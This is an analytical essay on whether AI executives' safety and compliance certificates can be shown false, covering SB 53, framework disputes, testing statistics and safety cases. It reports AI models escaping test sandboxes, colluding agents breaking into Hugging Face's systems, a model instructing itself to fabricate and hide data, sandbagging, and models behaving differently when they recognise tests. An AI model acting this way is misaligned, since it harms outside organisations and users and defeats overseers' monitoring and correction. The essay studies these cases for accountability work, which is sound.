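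The fourth clause only gives permission, so no conduct could breach it. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) contains both requirements and permissions. It requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage of development or deployment to the next, so a single model that advanced without one would show a claim of compliance to be false. It also says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is true whether or not the group reviews any.

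### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the Act by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. Those safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

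The two sides agreed on most of the facts. OpenAI accepted that it was treating the model as High and that its own staff were using it. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use was not adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment, because the monitors reviewed the model's activity only afterwards. The two sides disagreed about whether the *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards against those risks.

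The clause is in a table with separate columns for capability thresholds, the associated risks and the safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column describes a model that bypasses OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a task such as a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction. OpenAI said it had meant the autonomy condition to apply to the safeguards too. It called the wording ambiguous and promised to make its meaning clearer in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

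Calvin is right if the safeguards column is read alone, because nobody would guess from it that autonomy mattered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards. That passing remark fits the Midas Project's reading better, and its author had no stake in the later dispute. But OpenAI's reading also has some basis. A safeguard normally addresses the risk listed beside it, and this risk requires both capabilities. Another table in the framework has a row for long-range autonomy, which calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any category. That row would add little for cybersecurity if a High rating were already enough to require the safeguards.

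OpenAI could have satisfied the stricter reading by proving the same fact it relied on under its own reading, that the model lacked the autonomy to do serious harm. In an appendix, OpenAI lists showing this through evaluations as one of several ways to establish that a model is safe from misalignment. The choice of reading therefore matters mainly for who bears the burden of proof. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to demonstrate the lack of autonomy before widespread internal use, while on OpenAI's reading it had no such duty unless the model had that autonomy.

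The evidence was thin either way. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies. The results it published were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

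The company was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. On autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it concluded that the model had not shown the capability. The framework doesn't require equal caution about both, so this inconsistency is not a breach, but someone reading a bare certificate would not learn about such a choice.

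It is also unclear which document counted under SB 53. OpenAI now distinguishes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, from its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers its own approach and sometimes goes beyond the law. If a separate legal framework was already in place in February, breaching the *Preparedness Framework* might not have violated SB 53's duty to follow the framework, although the Act's ban on misleading statements about compliance could still have applied. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

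If an OpenAI officer had signed the specimen process certificate for that period, a court would have had to interpret the framework, much as it interprets a contract, to decide whether the certificate was true. No log would have settled the question. The ambiguity would have helped the officer, since it is hard to prove that someone knew a statement was false when its meaning was in dispute. The Midas Project's complaint about timing therefore seems fair. OpenAI published its clarification on the day of the release, and settling the wording earlier would have given an officer something much clearer to sign.

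Another dispute arose in July, this time over the Critical threshold. When a model reaches it, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. That month, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the Critical criteria for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project's founder thought a plain reading supported this.

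On 1 September, OpenAI announced its first Critical designation, for a model called Astra, in *Path to Astra*. Training logs could show whether the company kept developing a model over the summer, but not that it had a duty to stop. That duty depends on what the model could do, which OpenAI determines itself. Checking the process claim therefore involves the same difficulties as checking a claim about the model.

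### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing deadline

The complaint about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like a simple matter of dates. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced. These are not a safety framework, but an officer could certify compliance with them in the same way. In August 2025, about 60 UK parliamentarians signed a letter from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, accused the company of breaking the commitments.

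The group set out the chronology in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*:

- On 25 March 2025, Google made the model available to anyone, free of charge, as an "experimental" release, with no information about safety testing.
- On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini said that there was no model card, Google's name for a system card, because the release was experimental.
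- On 16 April, Google published a model card with a "preview" version that was essentially the same model. The card made no mention of external testing.
- On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

Google published the model card 22 days after the public could use the model. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had reneged on earlier commitments by releasing the model without one. But the two commitments PauseAI cites set no deadline for publication. In the first, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and the late model card doesn't show otherwise. PauseAI recognises this and alleges only that Google violated the "spirit" of that commitment.

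The letter's explicit allegation concerns the eighth commitment, in which companies promised to explain how governments and other outside bodies are involved in assessing risks, "if at all". According to PauseAI, Google's reports up to June named no external testers and did not state whether governments had taken part, and Google had not answered when Fortune asked about the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. This is a much stronger case, but when the letter came out, a spokesperson told TIME that Google was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute had been among the testers. Google also said that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. Because the commitment sets no deadline, Google could argue that it had now given the explanation, even though it was five months late by any ordinary standard.

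The dispute was also about what "deploying" means. The parliamentarians argued that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed, whatever the company calls it, and this is surely the ordinary meaning. They asked Google to adopt that definition and a timetable for its reports. SB 53 has since set both a definition and a timetable for the developers it covers. They must publish their report before or when they deploy a new model, and deploying means making the model available to outsiders for use, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If that rule had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, two public web pages would probably have been enough to show that a certificate was false, although Google might have claimed the exception for evaluation.

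### Changing the framework under the certificate

Even a precisely worded certificate can change meaning from year to year, because it refers to a document that the company may rewrite. In its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

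The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also thought that a single company might not be able to implement some of the strongest safeguards. The new version relies more on public safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had continued developing a model in January 2026 without safeguards it considered adequate. An officer who certified compliance with the framework would have signed a false statement, but the same certificate could have been true if the company had done the same thing in March with a rival close behind.

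This doesn't make the amendment dishonest. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should withdraw it openly, and even the Midas Project's founder said SB 53 lets companies change their plans if they don't violate them or lie about them. Anthropic's argument about competitors may also be correct. But a pledge to pause is valuable mainly when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to amend the pledge. A certificate of compliance doesn't protect the public against such an amendment.

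OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses the same problem. If a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and stays more protective than the competitor. The public acknowledgement at least leaves a record that someone can check. OpenAI can also rewrite the whole document, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it was preparing another version in August 2026, after the July incident.

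Drafters can reduce this problem by requiring the officer to list every version in force during the year, with dates, and attach the changes. An officer signing for 2026 at Anthropic would then certify compliance with the old policy until 23 February and with its successors afterwards. Drafters also need to address a gap in SB 53, which gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. During that time, the company may be following rules that nobody outside has seen. The word "published" in the specimen helps, because it seems to hold the company to the old text until the new one appears.

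### True certificates for dangerous models

The main objection to process certificates is that an officer could truthfully certify compliance with a weak framework while the company released a model that helps a terrorist build a weapon. The certificate might even make matters worse by giving the release an official look.

A serious accident can happen without violating current California law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that the company revealed it voluntarily. The fact that the incident fell outside those rules is not evidence that OpenAI had followed its framework.

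The objection also concerns incentives. Suppose one developer promises to run a particular biology test within 30 days of finishing training, while a rival promises to evaluate biological risk "as appropriate". If both run their tests on day 40, only the first developer's officer would be unable to certify truthfully that the company kept its promise. If officers also face personal penalties, they will want their lawyers to remove every number from the framework before they sign. OpenAI's arrangement gives this worry some support, because its legal department oversees updates to the framework that covers its legal obligations, while its more ambitious commitments are in a separate document. An innocent explanation is that the laws use different definitions and thresholds from OpenAI's own. Still, if officers had to certify only the legal document, a company would have good reason to put as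 little in it as possible.

Publication can expose weak frameworks, as defenders of process certificates argue. Outsiders criticise a new framework's wording within weeks, sometimes days. The April 2025 commentary on OpenAI's framework complained that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance, so that it wasn't "much of a commitment". The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the company had published the clause. But OpenAI did not accept the stricter reading, and promised instead to clarify the text in favour of the narrower duty. Publicity works when customers, investors or legislators act on it, and most of them will not read a table of safeguards.

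The state can set minimum contents for safety frameworks. SB 53 requires frameworks to address ten topics, but a company can do so in vague language. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring that an outsider be able to tell whether the developer had followed its protocol. A regulator could require each framework to name its evaluations, give a deadline for each, identify who approves a release and define "deployment". Permissive clauses could remain, but they would not count towards the minimum. A legislature could also borrow the contract-law rule that courts read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it. Under that rule, a company would gain much less from vagueness, and OpenAI's argument about GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have failed.

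Requiring minimum contents for a safety framework would stop a company from certifying compliance with an empty document, and outside auditors could then check the company's records against the framework. The requirements would not establish which test results ought to block a release. A rule that a company must test whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen, and publish the score within 30 days, is easy to write and enforce. To set the score above which the model is too dangerous, the regulator would need the kind of knowledge about models that the specimen safety certificate presupposes.

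## How a claim that a model is safe can be shown false

In the specimen safety certificate, the signer states that "Model M, as deployed, poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm." This is true if *p*, the chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe over some period, is no higher than *t*, the highest chance that counts as reasonable. The signer gives no figure for either.

Evidence bears only on *p*, the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Two signers who agree on *p* can still disagree about whether it is reasonable, and more testing can't settle that disagreement. Somebody with authority, such as a legislature or a regulator, has to set *t*, the highest chance that counts as reasonable.

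The certificate can still be shown false when *p* is very high. If good evidence put *p* at one in three, nobody could seriously defend the signer. But most arguments about real models concern much smaller probabilities, where sensible people disagree.

Courts sometimes set a standard after the event. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. To apply this reasoning to a model, a court would need to know how much an extra safeguard would have lowered *p*, and experts would probably disagree about that. The officer would also learn what "unreasonable" meant only after signing.

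Developers have not supplied a figure either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as interchangeable with "does not pose unacceptable risk", which is sensible but leaves "unacceptable" undefined. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work when proceeding would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". It has also argued that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, which suggests that the industry lacks them now. In AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, the UK's AI Security Institute offers to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. (The proposed FRONTIER Act attempts a legal definition of acceptable risk mitigation.)

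A usable standard must also specify a period and whether the risk is counted per model or for the whole company. A risk of 1% a year is almost 10% over a decade. If a company has 20 models in use and each carries an independent risk of 0.1% a year, the company's total risk is about 2% a year, even though an officer could describe each model's risk as tiny.

### What clean tests prove

Suppose a developer tests a model *n* times and it never fails. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p* per trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything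 All Right?* (1983).

After 10,000 clean trials, the developer can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If customers use the model 100 million times, that rate would produce 30,000 failures. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million clean trials.

A test failure is usually a single bad answer, and very few bad answers would lead to a catastrophe. If one in a million did, 30,000 failures would imply a 3% chance of catastrophe, but if one in a billion did, the chance would be 0.003%. Nobody has measured this fraction, so even a precise failure rate leaves *p* uncertain by orders of magnitude.

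The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. If the 10,000 trials are variations on 50 scenarios, they may carry little more information than 50 trials, which would raise the upper bound to about 6%. Testers also draw requests from a list, whereas a determined attacker searches for a request that works, repeats it and perhaps shares it. A failure that testers would see once in a million random attempts could then occur on every attempt the attacker makes.

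Engineers faced this problem before AI companies did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that must not fail more than about once in a billion hours, a figure common in civil aviation. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so testing can't establish such a rate directly. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if a system has run for some length of time without failing, an observer with no other knowledge should give it only about an even chance of running that long again.

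Developers use several safeguards, but these can fail together. OpenAI describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. If each layer missed one attack in 100, and they failed independently, all four would miss only one in 100 million. However, Butler and Finelli also warned against assuming that redundant software fails independently, and two of Anthropic's safeguards have since failed together. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting disabled both the filters against biological-weapons help and the logs that might have revealed the problem on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations passed through these platforms, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic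 later used a model to search the conversations, which turned up 1,197 suspicious ones, and found no clear malicious use.

### What quiet years prove

If tests can't settle the matter, waiting to see what happens provides only limited evidence. Suppose one person thinks the annual probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% and another thinks it is 10%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%, if the first person is right, and 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, if the second is. Ten such years are therefore about 2.6 times as likely under the lower figure, and someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should end up about 72% confident in the lower one.

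A single catastrophe would favour the higher figure by 10 to 1, because it would be ten times as likely if that figure were right. If it came straight after the ten quiet years, the combined evidence would favour the higher figure by almost 4 to 1. It would take 32 quiet years to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

Experience is even less informative about smaller risks. Ten years without an incident favour an annual probability of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about 1.1 to 1. A regulator might well consider the first acceptable and the second intolerable, but those ten years would hardly help it tell which is correct.

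All these figures depend on the assumption that the risk stays the same each year, which favors the argument from experience. Developers replace their leading models every few months, usually with more capable ones. A good record for last year's models is some evidence about the company's habits, but rather weak evidence about a model that can do things its predecessors couldn't.

Smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes, so they could show sooner that a safety claim is false, provided somebody counts them properly. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unauthorised or unexpected model behaviour. In one case, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The company cautioned that the reports do not show how often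 such behaviour occurs. The count of incidents is also incomplete. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them publicly.

Anthropic's search of its own records shows how hard it can be even to count safety incidents. In July, the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a fourth case, from January, was in transcripts the scan had left out. The company found those transcripts in August while preparing files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else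 as serious. This search was much better, but its result still depends on the initial scan flagging the right 2% and on Claude reading them correctly. An officer who had signed a statement in July that there were three incidents would have been shown to be wrong within weeks, despite the company's large and apparently sincere effort.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models may also behave differently because they are being tested, a problem that aircraft software does not have. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Later models may well do better.

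Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that recognising a test changes what a model does. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information relevant to its task. Over 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested, and experiments that varied this awareness showed that it reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use, where the rate may be higher than 0.4%.

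In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). The company also discussed "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of a dangerous capability, either because a person told it to or by its own choice.

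Testers can fail to elicit what a model can do because it sandbags, but probably more often because they give it poor tools, too little time or badly written instructions. Extra trials do not solve either problem. Ten thousand attempts with the wrong tools give a very precise estimate, but only of how the model performs with those tools. The rule of three accounts for bad luck but not for an error that repeats in every trial.

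Discarding every test that a model's reasoning suggests it recognised may not work, as one of Anthropic's incidents shows. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic found that the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this. Researchers then altered the transcript to make it more obvious that the situation was real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. This single transcript can't show how often a model would behave this way, but it is evidence against the view that the model attacked only because it thought it could do no real harm.

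Real use can also differ from the tests in ways that nobody planned. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model designed to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company built new evaluations from these failures before restoring limited access. That was a sensible response, but the tests improved only after the model had passed the old ones and gone into use.

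### What developers now assert

No major developer appears to have signed anything as broad as the specimen safety certificate. The closest statement may be Anthropic's argument in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to later catastrophes. Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, contains several narrower findings.

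| Finding on Claude Opus 5.5 | What could count against it |
| --- | --- |
| It has CB-1 capabilities, meaning it could help make known chemical or biological weapons | Tests in which it gave no meaningful help |
| It lacks CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel weapons | Tests in which it replaced scarce human experts |
| Internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development because of AI | The same measures, recalculated |
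| The company sees "no indication" that it can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities | Evidence that the company had already seen one |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low" | Serious incidents, but no agreed number of them |

The third finding is the easiest to check because it contains a number and refers to records. The fourth is weaker than it looks because it covers only what Anthropic had seen when it made the statement in September. If an outside researcher found such a capability in October, the statement would still be true. The same applies to Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards).

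The second finding depends partly on where the company sets the threshold. According to the iXBT article, Anthropic narrowed its CB-2 threshold in August from models that significantly help malicious actors to those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. A model that significantly helps malicious actors but doesn't replace scarce expertise would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, even with the same test results. The company may have had good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague. But a reader comparing a "yes" in one year with a "no" in the next needs to know whether the difference comes from the model or from a change in the threshold.

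The fifth finding is the closest to "no unreasonable risk", and its history shows how evidence can change a graded claim. In June, the summary of one system card gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. Testing the model could not have shown a reader which word was wrong. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited the "very low" rating of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, and noted that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Three weeks later, the August risk report raised the rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

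So evidence can change a verbal rating, which is to Anthropic's credit, but it can't easily refute one, because the company has never had to say how many incidents, or how serious, are compatible with "very low". In *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026), Anthropic traced the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and said that earlier system cards had described both. If an outsider had argued in June that these traits ruled out "very low", neither the outsider nor Anthropic could have proved who was right.

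Outside review currently helps less than it could. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August risk report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's own report. A reviewer with only that report can find flaws in its argument but cannot discover that a transcript is missing. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

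Deeper access would help, but only to a limited extent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change.

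### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. The writer of a safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can challenge a particular step rather than an unsupported claim.

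Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has roughly this form. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four subsidiary claims support the second of these. They concern experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, how the company trained the models in question, and its assessment of their alignment. On their own, the four support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

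The step up to "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four can fail independently. Suppose two checks would each miss a badly misaligned model one time in ten. If the misses are independent, both checks will miss it one time in 100. But if both rely on behaviour in tests, and the model recognises tests, they will tend to fail together, and the figure could stay close to one in ten. One limitation of the argument that Anthropic lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A safety case makes this dependence visible, which may be its main advantage over a rating.

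Refuting one step does not show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's February risk report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, even though the filters there were off when it was published. The discovery of this gap in April removed part of the basis for the company's conclusion, but no known catastrophe or malicious use followed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that the company retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The gap would have been evidence against an officer's February certificate that "the risk is very low", but it would have refuted a certificate that "the filters operate on every platform where people outside the company use our models".

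On 28 September 2026, after the July intrusion, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, the company called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.) OpenAI would like this documentation to become a safety case, which it describes as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, and it called this goal an "aspirational north star". It conceded that it may be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

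OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. Several would produce evidence that somebody could check. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress, and keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process. Since these safety cases concern training, even an excellent one would not by itself support a certificate about Model M "as deployed".

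### What the Hugging Face intrusion would have refuted

The July 2026 intrusion is the best available test of what a serious accident does to a signed claim. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions on internet access and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their behavior was far from independent, so anyone who had treated them as 1,200 separate trials would have badly misjudged the chance that hundreds would misbehave at once.

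Suppose an OpenAI officer had signed each of the following statements at the end of July.

| Statement | Effect of the intrusion |
| --- | --- |
| "Model M, as deployed, poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm." | Does not refute it |
| "The risk that our models take harmful unauthorised actions, in testing or in use, is low." | Counts against it, but "low" has no agreed meaning |
| "Our test environments kept models off the live internet this year." | Refutes it |
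| "No model of ours accessed another organisation's systems without permission this year." | Refutes it |

The intrusion does not show that the specimen safety certificate is false, for two reasons. The models were being tested, and the certificate covers models only "as deployed". The certificate also concerns catastrophes, and nothing reported about the intrusion comes near SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The second reason would apply even if a released model had done the same thing.

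The intrusion is still evidence about the models. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer with good control over its models has a 2% chance of such an accident in a year, and one with poor control has a 20% chance. The accident is then 10 times as likely under poor control, the same ratio as for the catastrophe in the earlier example, but it does much less harm. Anthropic evidently accepts that less harmful accidents count as evidence, because it raised its general misalignment rating after accidents that happened only in tests.

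Tests are sometimes harsher than real use. Anthropic's models ran without the cyber safeguards that its released models have, as is standard in such evaluations, so the incidents may overstate the danger to customers. This is a good argument for interpreting a claim about deployed models narrowly. It does not justify leaving training and testing out of every certificate, because a break-in harms an outside organisation just as much when the model is unreleased.

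A process certificate could leave the same gap. OpenAI says the risk assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models it has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. To cover accidents like July's, either kind of certificate has to name training and testing.

### Claims that a repeat test could refute

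The third and fourth statements in the table are falsifiable because they are narrow. An officer can make a similarly narrow claim about a model's safety by naming the version, the safeguards, the test and the highest acceptable failure rate. For example:

> On 1 December 2026, version 3 of Model M, with the safeguards its customers receive, gave prohibited help with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests like those in outside evaluator E's private biology test.

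The company would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the model fails on at most 1 in 1,000 requests. Someone who doubted the claim could ask the evaluator to run 10,000 fresh requests of the same kind, and neither side would have to define "unreasonable" to interpret the result. If the claim is true, the model should fail about ten times or fewer, and the chance of 16 or more failures is less than 5%. If the true failure rate is twice what the officer claimed, that chance rises to about 84%.

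The same approach works for safeguards and for comparisons between models.

| Bounded claim | Repeat test | Result that would count strongly against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor catches at least 95% of violations of a listed kind | Plant 200 violations | 16 or more missed |
| No model can reach the live internet from the training environment | An outside team tries for two weeks | One success |
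| Model M takes hard-to-reverse actions less often than Model L on a named set of tasks | Run both models on new tasks of the same kind | Model M clearly does so more often |

The test needs to be private because a developer that knew the questions could train the model to answer them correctly, deliberately or by accident. The evaluator also has to write new questions each time the test is repeated. Even then, the result would not show how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, so a careful signer would report how often the model appeared to recognise the test.

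Critics can fairly object that a company will choose bounds it can easily meet. An officer could truthfully certify a dozen of them while the model remained dangerous in some way that nobody had tested. Bounded claims also don't establish how a rate of 1 failure in 1,000 translates into a probability of catastrophe, which only an argument like a safety case can attempt. Bounded claims are useful as premises in that argument because somebody with access to the model could refute one in weeks.

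Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A bounded claim should likewise expire when the company changes the model or its safeguards. The company should also have to preserve the certified version with its safeguards and let the evaluator use it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. If a company retired a model that quickly and kept no working copy, the evaluator would have nothing to test.

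## What a signer can honestly say

An officer can be dishonest in signing a claim even if it is narrow enough for an evaluator to retest. She might think the claim is false when she signs it, though it turns out to be true. She might believe it without having checked anything, or know that it is true but that readers will take it to mean something more reassuring.

### Executives who warn of catastrophe

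On 12 September 2026, members of Congress asked AI companies for assurances much like those in the specimen safety certificate. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he would "certify you can turn off your models and agents, now and in the future". Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote that if OpenAI could not guarantee safety and monitor GPT-6 Astra effectively, the public should lose access to it. Representative Ro Khanna asked Amodei for his "P(doom)", his estimate of the probability of disaster.

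Amodei had just called for companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face intrusion, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, hundreds of times SB 53's threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as The State of AI reported, and put the probability above 10% within a decade.

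Amodei could probably have sincerely signed the specimen safety certificate for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released ten days after his essay, because he was worried about systems more capable than the ones his company was selling, and the certificate covers one model as it is now.

A single model can carry a small risk even if the whole field carries a large one. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year. If 50 models worldwide shared that risk equally, each would account for roughly 1 in 5,000 a year, which an executive might sincerely consider reasonable.

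Equal shares are unrealistic, however, because a leading company's newest model surely carries more of the risk than an old or small one. If Model M carried a fifth of the risk, the figure would be about 1 in 500 a year. Hubinger also estimated the chance of the worst possible outcome, while a certificate using SB 53's definition would cover any incident with more than 50 deaths, which must be more likely.

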